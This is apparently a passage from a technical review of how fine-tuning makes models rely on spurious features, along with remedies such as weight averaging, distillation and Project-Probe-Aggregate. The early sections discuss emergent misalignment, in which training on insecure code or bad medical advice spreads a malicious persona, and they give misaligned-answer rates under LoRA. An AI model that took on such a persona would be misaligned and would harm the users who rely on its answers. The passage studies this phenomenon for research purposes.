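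The educational control fits this argument, and so does inoculation, in which the training prompts include an instruction to show the unwanted trait. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that the instruction brings the model's outputs closer to the training data, so training does less to make the trait a general habit. Only instructions with a relevant meaning worked. However, emergent misalignment can't require surprise from safety training, because Wang and colleagues also found it in models without such training.

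The two-persona example shows a problem with the general argument. The next table keeps $R = 50$ and varies how likely the malicious persona is before training.

| Probability of the persona before training | Gradient |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The most surprising persona produces almost no gradient, because the model uses it so rarely that a small change in $b$ barely affects any answer. The gradient is largest for a persona that is uncommon but still sometimes used.

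More generally, the gradient for a weight is the error in the output multiplied by the weight's effect on the output. Surprise makes the error larger, but the weight's effect depends on how strongly the network already represents the feature. In the earlier two-weight model, for example, the output weight $a_i$ grew in proportion to the first-layer weight $w_i$. The rival claim, that fine-tuning favours features that are already strong, is about this effect. It also agrees with the theory of diagonal networks, where a large pretrained coefficient makes a feature easier to reuse.

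The two claims are therefore compatible. A malicious persona may be strong because the pretraining data contain many villains, and surprising because villains rarely help with code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an account of this kind, in which insecure code fits malicious or sarcastic characters better than it fits a competent assistant, so training on it shifts the model towards those characters.

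Nadaf's measurements of the first training step give the third assumption only weak support. He calculated how much that step would raise the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Insecure code raised it more than the educational version did, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two shared. After adjusting for the size of the gradients, ordinary chat data pushed in the same direction slightly more than insecure code. One would expect a bigger difference if the malicious persona dominated the gradient. But the model he used may be a poor one for this test, because training it on insecure code didn't leave it more misaligned than training it on the educational version.

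Researchers could separate the effects of surprise and strength by measuring both before fine-tuning, for many incidental properties such as a formal tone or a political slant. Surprise is how improbable the property is in the model's answers to the training prompts. Strength is how much the property's probability on unrelated prompts changes when the weights change by a fixed small amount. Researchers would then fine-tune the model on the same task with each property added to the training data in turn, and measure how far the property spreads. Comparing equally surprising properties of different strengths, and equally strong ones that differ in surprise, would show which factor matters more.

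Using inoculation to vary surprise in such an experiment introduces a confound, because inoculation also gives the model an instruction to associate with the trait. The model might then learn to show the trait only when that instruction is present.

### When two text features always agree

An informal set of experiments from 2026 measured feature strength directly, although in classifiers and not in models that write free text. The researcher paired up 37 features of a passage, such as whether it is in Spanish or contains code. For each pair, the two features agreed in every training example, so all the code might be in Spanish and all the prose in English. The researcher trained Qwen3-1.7B to sort these passages into two categories, X and Y, then tested it on passages where the features disagreed, such as English code and Spanish prose, to see which feature it had learned to follow.

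A single strength score for each feature predicted the winner well. When the scores were fitted to the other pairs, the higher-scoring feature won 92.4% of the held-out contests under full fine-tuning and 96.5% with linear probes. Pretraining presumably did not link X with either Spanish or code, so both pairings should be about equally surprising. The consistent winners therefore suggest that something other than surprise affects which feature wins, at least in classification.

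But strength under probing was only weakly correlated with strength under fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned model could still come to rely on a feature that was weak under probing. For probes, a feature's strength closely followed how far it moved the model's average activations, which agrees with the earlier argument that linear probes favour high-variance directions. That measure predicted strength under fine-tuning less well, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Measuring activations at the last token, just before the model answers, raised the correlation to 0.85.

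Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest features. This is consistent with the results on emergent misalignment, where a harmful persona spread, because recognising harmful text and writing it are different tasks. An automated research system carried out much of the research. The researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but put the chance that the overall account was right at about 80%.

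### Does LoRA protect against incidental properties?

LoRA can make a model pick up an incidental property more than full fine-tuning does, even though it limits how much the model can change. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code, LoRA at rank 32 produced misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning. In a separate series of runs, the rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. LoRA also moved the model's activations towards the misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it.

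They suggest that a low-rank update has too little freedom to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it reuses an existing persona that would write such code. Full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn the narrow skill. This pattern doesn't hold for all data or models. On bad medical advice, full fine-tuning produced about 22% misaligned answers, and on insecure code, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had low rates of misaligned answers at every LoRA rank.

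The result shows a limit of the kernel theory described earlier, in which LoRA and full fine-tuning behave almost identically if training is lazy and the rank is large enough. Very low ranks don't meet the second condition, and the activations moved in opposite directions, which suggests that the two methods found different solutions.

*FiLoRA* compares the methods on spurious cues in the input. In one task, models identify a film's genre from its plot and poster, and the cues are the poster's colours and lettering. In the other two, they recognise emotions in recordings of actors, and the cues include background and demographic features. As the first section noted, removing the cues made predictions unstable after both LoRA and full fine-tuning, but also in models steered only by a prompt. Accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers suppressed only some of the cues, and the pattern was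 similar on all three datasets. These results do not suggest that LoRA by itself prevents reliance on spurious cues.

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

The experiments on emergent misalignment described here mostly used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Developers also train models on preferences. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad.

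In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared the three methods on Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They built nine training sets with a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. In some, the chosen answers contained an irrelevant date or word that the rejected ones lacked. In others, the chosen answers fell within an unusually narrow range, such as sums that were all between 1 and 5.

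| Task | Most accurate method | Effect of raising spurious data from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | SFT in most settings | Large drop when the chosen answers were all "no answer"; mixed elsewhere |
| Arithmetic word problems | DPO and KTO | Little change, or a slight rise |
| Instructions with constraints | No consistent winner | Drop in most cases when the chosen answers used only three words; low accuracy throughout on the other two sets |

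On some of the document tasks, models trained with SFT answered correctly about 40% to 48% of the time, compared with 30% to 34% for those trained with DPO and KTO. Shuieh and colleagues suspect that learning to reproduce a whole answer makes the model attend to the useful parts of the document, while preference training makes it put too much weight on whatever distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones.

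That explanation is plausible, but the accuracies don't test it. A method can score higher because it teaches the task better, even if the trained model relies on the date just as much. The change from 10% to 90% is more informative, and it doesn't consistently favour any method. To measure reliance, one would have to compare how often the trained and original models add an unnecessary date.

Shuieh and colleagues also didn't test the kind of property that causes emergent misalignment. A tone shared by the chosen and rejected answers would largely cancel in DPO's comparison, whereas SFT would train the model to reproduce it. If only the chosen answers had the tone, DPO would reward it directly. The spread of a persona under preference training may therefore depend on whether the rejected answers share it, which the experiments didn't vary.

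## Do changes to fine-tuning that theory recommends reduce spurious reliance?

If a theory correctly explains why fine-tuned models rely on spurious features, removing the proposed cause should reduce that reliance, so testing a remedy also tests the theory behind it. Some remedies keep the model close to its pretrained state, which should help if fine-tuning damages useful features learned in pretraining. Others change the data or the loss, which should help if ordinary training leads the model to use spurious features.

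### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tune a model in the ordinary way and then average its weights with the pretrained ones. If $\theta_0$ are the pretrained weights and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones, their method, WiSE-FT, uses

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the shift. The pretrained model needs an output layer that already works for the task, which CLIP can build from the class names.

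The table gives their results for a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. The shifted test sets include sketches, paintings and photographs of objects in unusual settings.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Output layer trained | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Output layer trained, then averaged halfway | 83.7% | 75.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
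| Full fine-tuning, then averaged halfway | 86.8% | 76.9% |

After full fine-tuning, the averaged model beats both the pretrained model and the fine-tuned model on both measures. This is surprising because averaging two networks trained separately from random weights usually gives a network no better than chance. But fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and seems to stay in a region where accuracy remains high along the straight line back to them.

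Some kinds of fine-tuning may move a model's weights out of the shared low-loss region. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* argued that a loss barrier between two networks means they use different mechanisms. If so, averaging should work worst after fine-tuning that changes which cues a model uses. In one result that fits this prediction, *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP on partly masked images, and halfway averaging lost its usual advantage. The paper suggests that the weights may have left the shared region.

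When fine-tuning changes only the output layer, averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned models' weights is the same as averaging their outputs, so the benefit can't depend on the shape of the loss. Wortsman and colleagues found that the two models make different mistakes. They also found that the pretrained model is more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, so the model that is more likely to be right tends to have more influence on the averaged output.

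*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) explains the benefit of averaging by counting features. In its example, the pretrained model uses two core features and four spurious ones, the fine-tuned model uses one core feature and six spurious ones, and the models have no features in common. To simplify, suppose there are two classes, each feature has one vote, and the spurious features vote at random after the shift. The pretrained model is then right 81% of the time and the fine-tuned one 66%, but adding their votes together gives 83%, because independent errors partly cancel. If the fine-tuned model's six spurious features include the pretrained model's four, those four count twice and accuracy falls to 75%. As with LEVI, averaging works best if the two models rely on different spurious features.

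### Distillation from a fixed or a moving teacher

Distillation constrains a model during training, instead of afterwards, by penalising differences between its outputs and those of a second model, called the teacher. *TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for CLIP-like models with a linear image encoder $W$, which starts at $W_0$, and a frozen text encoder. Fine-tuning minimises $\tfrac12\|WX - Y\|^2$, where the columns of $X$ are the training images and the target $Y$ pulls each image towards its own caption and away from the others.

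Let $P$ project onto the directions present in the training images, and let $W^\star$ be the smallest matrix that fits the target best. Ordinary fine-tuning ends at

$$W_{\text{FT}} = W_0(I - P) + W^\star.$$

It leaves the pretrained encoder alone in directions that the data lack, as in Kumar and colleagues' theorem, and replaces it everywhere else. With the pretrained model as a fixed teacher and a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|WX - W_0X\|^2$, training ends at

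$$W_0\left(I - \tfrac{1}{1+\lambda}P\right) + \tfrac{1}{1+\lambda}W^\star.$$

Substituting $W_{\text{FT}}$ into the WiSE-FT formula gives the same expression with $\alpha = 1/(1+\lambda)$, so a fixed teacher and weight averaging are equivalent in the linear model. Neither quite reaches the best fit to the new task.

A moving teacher, whose weights are a running average of the model's weights during training, is meant to remove this limitation. The usual version, an exponential moving average, favours recent steps, so its weights approach the model's and the penalty fades. TRACER averages over the whole run and counts the beginning and end more heavily, which makes the penalty last longer. Theorem 3.4 states that the model then converges to $W^\star$ in the directions present in the data.

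But ordinary fine-tuning also converges to $W^\star$ in those directions and leaves the others unchanged. In the linear theory, TRACER therefore has no long-run advantage over fine-tuning without a teacher. Any benefit must come from stopping after a limited number of steps, which the paper emphasises, or from the nonlinearity of real networks.

### What the coloured digits test

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues tested the theory on a small nonlinear model pretrained to match grey handwritten digits with captions. They fine-tuned it on a task in which 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 were red and 95% of the digits from 5 to 9 were blue. Colour is the spurious cue, but using it also improves performance on the new task.

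All the methods learned the colour task, but they differed in how much of the original digit task they forgot. Ordinary fine-tuning cut accuracy on grey digits from 96.8% to 59.0%. The reported accuracy loss was 13.6% with a penalty on changes to the weights, 1.8% with a fixed teacher and 0.1% with a moving teacher.

The experiment is good evidence that distillation preserves an old skill. It provides little evidence about spurious reliance, because grey digits have no colour to mislead the model. A model could recognise every grey digit and still rely on colour whenever it is present.

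The larger experiments used three CLIP networks fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy across shifted test sets, with four sets for ViT-B/16 and five for each of the other networks. CaRot is an earlier method whose teacher is an exponential moving average.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 42.5% | 59.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.0% | 57.1% | 64.1% |
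| Fixed teacher | not reported | 59.6% | not reported |
| CaRot | 42.7% | 64.0% | 74.1% |
| TRACER | 42.7% | 65.5% | 75.3% |

TRACER did much better than ordinary fine-tuning on the two vision transformers, without losing ImageNet accuracy, but hardly better on the ResNet. It beat the fixed teacher by 6 points, but that gap doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's movement, because TRACER also combines four kinds of distillation loss. A cleaner comparison changed only how the teacher weights the stages of training. On ViT-B/16, average accuracy on five shifted datasets was 62.8% with the most weight on the middle of training and 64.2% with the most weight on the start and end. This difference is in the direction expected from the argument for a lasting penalty, but it is small.

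None of these test sets contains a planted cue, so as with WiSE-FT, the results concern OOD accuracy in general.

### When the pretrained model has the bad cue

Staying close to the pretrained model should help only if that model relies on the spurious feature less than the fine-tuned one does. The 90%/95% example from the first section shows both cases. Weight averaging and a fixed teacher are equivalent in a linear model, so they share a column. Each cell gives the weights on the core and spurious cues, followed by accuracy when the spurious cue becomes random.

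| Agreement of the spurious cue with the label in pretraining | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80, 0.00 (90%) | 0.32, 0.67 (50%) | 0.56, 0.34 (90%) |
| 99% | 0.08, 0.92 (50%) | 0.32, 0.67 (50%) | 0.20, 0.79 (50%) |

In the first row, going halfway back restores the full 90%, although the model keeps some weight on the spurious cue. In the second row, fine-tuning had reduced reliance on the cue, and going back restores part of that reliance.

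The best available evidence is in *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which includes WiSE-FT as a baseline. They froze CLIP's features and trained only an output layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy. In the MetaShift dataset, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the spurious feature is whether the picture was taken indoors.

| Dataset and CLIP network | No fine-tuning | Trained output layer | WiSE-FT |
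|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 54.2% | 7.9% | 49.8% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 26.5% | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 55.0% | 11.9% | 85.6% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 27.0% | 28.3% | 80.0% |
| MetaShift, ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 75.4% | 86.2% |
| MetaShift, ViT-L/14 | 93.2% | 84.6% | 93.9% |

The Waterbirds results fit the prediction. CLIP already did badly on the worst group before fine-tuning, and averaging never beat the better of the two models. With ViT-L/14, the averaged model's scores are identical to the fine-tuned model's, which would happen if tuning the average had given the fine-tuned model all the weight.

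The CelebA results seem to contradict the prediction, since both models did badly there and their average did well. The two models may have failed on different groups. If CLIP calls too many people blond and the trained layer calls too few men blond, averaging the models can cancel the errors. Worst-group accuracy doesn't identify the worst group, so two low scores aren't evidence of a shared cue. A cleaner test would apply WiSE-FT to networks with a known inherited bias, such as those Salman and colleagues pretrained on images with yellow squares.

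The pretrained model may also have nothing useful to contribute. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), CLIP without fine-tuning scored about 50%, no better than guessing, on Camelyon, a two-class task of finding tumours in tissue images. But a pretrained model with low accuracy can still help. Wortsman and colleagues found gains of 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 points on wildlife images, although CLIP started below 30% on both. Those scores were still well above chance because the tasks have dozens of classes.

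### Amplifying the bias to find the minority

Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA) changes the loss rather than constraining the model. It is designed for data without group labels, so it first estimates which training examples belong to the minority groups. To do so, it deliberately trains a classifier that relies on the spurious feature and examines that classifier's mistakes.

**Project.** CLIP's text encoder turns each class name into a vector. If these vectors are the rows of $Z$, the matrix

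$$\Pi = I - Z^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}Z$$

removes their directions from the image features. A classifier trained on what is left has less information about the bird and should use the background more.

Proposition 1 gives the size of this effect in linear regression. If the spurious cue had weight $\gamma$ before the projection, its weight afterwards is

$$\gamma' = \gamma + \frac{r_s \cdot r_o}{r_s \cdot r_s}.$$

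Here $r_o$ is the part of the removed core contribution that the remaining features can't predict, and $r_s$ is the part of the spurious cue that they can't predict. Reliance on the spurious cue grows if $r_o$ and $r_s$ are positively correlated. In the 90%/95% example, removing the core cue raises the spurious weight from 0.67 to $0.67 + 0.32 \times 0.72 = 0.90$. If the core cue is perfect, as in Waterbirds, removing it raises the spurious weight from 0 to 0.90.

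In its probe step, PPA divides each class into the examples that the biased classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. It then trains a second output layer on the complete features to predict these guessed groups. During training, it adds $\tau \ln \beta_g$ to the score of group $g$, where $\beta_g$ is the group's share of the data and $\tau$ is close to 1. This term favors large groups, so the weights don't need to learn to favor them. PPA omits the term at test time, which removes the advantage.

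Aggregation sums the weights for each class's groups to get the final weights for that class. Each class has one group with a water background and one with a land background, so evidence about the background adds equally to both classes and cancels out.

According to Proposition 2, this rule minimises the average error across groups, but that isn't true in general. The best rule adds the likelihoods of the image under each group of a class, whereas PPA adds their logarithms. Suppose the likelihoods are 0.9 and 0.01 for the two waterbird groups and 0.3 for each landbird group. The best rule compares 0.91 with 0.6 and chooses waterbird. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so PPA compares 0.009 with 0.09 and chooses landbird. The two rules agree if each likelihood is a factor for the bird times a factor for the background, which may be roughly true of images made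 by pasting birds onto backgrounds.

The method works well in practice. The next table gives worst-group accuracy with CLIP's ResNet-50.

| Training of the output layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
| PPA without the correction for group size | 54.4% | 29.4% | 86.2% |
| PPA without the projection | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
| PPA | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
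| PPA with true group labels | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting, with group labels | 73.2% | 80.0% | 83.1% |

Leaving out the correction for group size lowers performance by 30 points on Waterbirds and 62 on CelebA, while leaving out the projection lowers it by 3 and 21. Using guessed groups worked almost as well as using true ones, even though fewer than half of the Waterbirds images that PPA flagged as minority examples came from the worst group.

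Ordinary training's 7.9% on Waterbirds is unusually low, which makes the improvement look larger than it typically is. On four other CLIP networks, ordinary training reached 57% to 67% and PPA reached 84% to 87%. With the ResNet-50, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 93.5% to 88.3%. Zhu and colleagues chose their models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels for that data. On BAR, a dataset of actions in unusual places that has no validation set, PPA raised worst-group accuracy from 54.9% to 76.8%, though CLIP without further training already reached 74.4%.

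CLIP's features stayed frozen, so all of these gains came from the output layer. This supports the earlier conclusion that on the standard benchmarks, much of the problem comes from how the output layer weights the features. PPA should fail if the features lack the core information or if the training data have no minority examples. It could also fail if the class name describes the cue. For example, the vector for "waterbird" may contain information about water, and the projection would then remove part of the cue that the biased classifier is supposed to use.

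### Training against many cues at once

Each of these methods deals with a single dataset and its spurious cue. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures can learn from many spurious cues to ignore new ones.

The researchers began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o proposed a spurious cue for 1,717 of these errors, and human annotators accepted 194. One cue was an umbrella, which could make a model answer that it is raining even though the sun is visible. For each case, they generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This directly tests reliance on a named cue, although the generated pictures may differ in other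 ways too.

They then fine-tuned two models from 2024 and early 2025, Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion), on about 80% of the cases and tested them on the rest. The table gives accuracy on the original pictures for the unseen cases and on ordinary questions from the same sources. Random guessing would score 40.7%.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen cues | Llama, ordinary | Qwen, unseen cues | Qwen, ordinary |
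|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original pictures with misleading cues | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with misleading cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on cues the models hadn't trained on. Practice with the question format can't explain this, since training on ordinary questions helped Llama only a little and Qwen not at all. Each test used only about 25 unseen cases, but the improvement is far larger than the variation between runs.

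Learning to ignore some cues helped the models ignore others, which the simplest linear theory doesn't predict. In Xue and colleagues' proposition, the weight on a cue absent from the fine-tuning data never changes, so learning to ignore umbrellas shouldn't help with ski poles. Fine-tuning must have changed how the models respond to something that many cues have in common. In 37% of the cases, the cue was the most prominent thing in the picture, and in another 33% it was an object that usually appears with the wrong answer.

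Yang and colleagues interpret the result as a general skill of attending to the whole scene, and the drop in accuracy on ordinary questions as a sign that models normally depend on shortcuts. But the models could instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer, because the answer suggested by the cue is wrong in every generated training picture. This new shortcut would also lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, where the obvious answer is usually right. Llama lost 17 points there and Qwen 14, and mixing in ordinary questions recovered only about half of the loss. Testing the fine-tuned models on pictures of umbrellas in the rain would help distinguish the two explanations.

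### What each remedy needs and where it should fail

The table covers the main remedies from this section and earlier ones. The last column mostly gives predictions from theory, and researchers have tested only some of them.

| Remedy | Mechanism it targets | Information needed | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP-FT | Feature distortion caused by a bad initial output layer | Task labels | The probe already follows the cue |
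| Weight averaging (WiSE-FT) | Loss of useful pretrained behaviour | A pretrained model that can already do the task | Both models rely on the same cue, or a loss barrier separates them |
| TRACER | The same loss, during training | Class names or captions | The pretrained model relies on the cue |
| Freeze then Train | Damage to pretrained features when the core feature is noisy | Balanced data for the output layer | The frozen features lack the core feature and the new data can't teach it |
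| Last-layer retraining | An output layer that overweights the cue | A small set with balanced groups | One feature mixes the core and spurious cues, or the core feature is missing |
| Whitening | A probe's preference for high-variance features | Task labels | The spurious feature has low variance or is the better predictor |
| Group DRO | Too little weight on minority examples | Group labels for the training set | A group is missing, or the network memorises it |
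| Project-Probe-Aggregate | The same, in the output layer | Class names, and group labels for validation | There are no minority examples, or the class name describes the cue |
| Data mixing (Dispel) | No corrective gradient for an inherited cue | Examples known to contain the cue | Nobody has identified the cue |
| LEVI | Different cues from pretraining and fine-tuning | Task labels and a second model | Both models rely on the same cue |
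| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | An old mechanism that survives ordinary fine-tuning | Examples with and without the cue | A loss barrier doesn't track the mechanism, as in linear models |
| GRASP | One dominant, incidental direction in the weight update | A first fine-tuning run | The task dominates the update, or the pretrained model already has the property |
| Inoculation | An unwanted trait that becomes a general habit | A description of the trait | The instruction, or something like it, appears after deployment |
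| Fine-tuning on varied misleading cases | A general tendency to follow prominent cues | Many verified cases | The obvious answer is correct |
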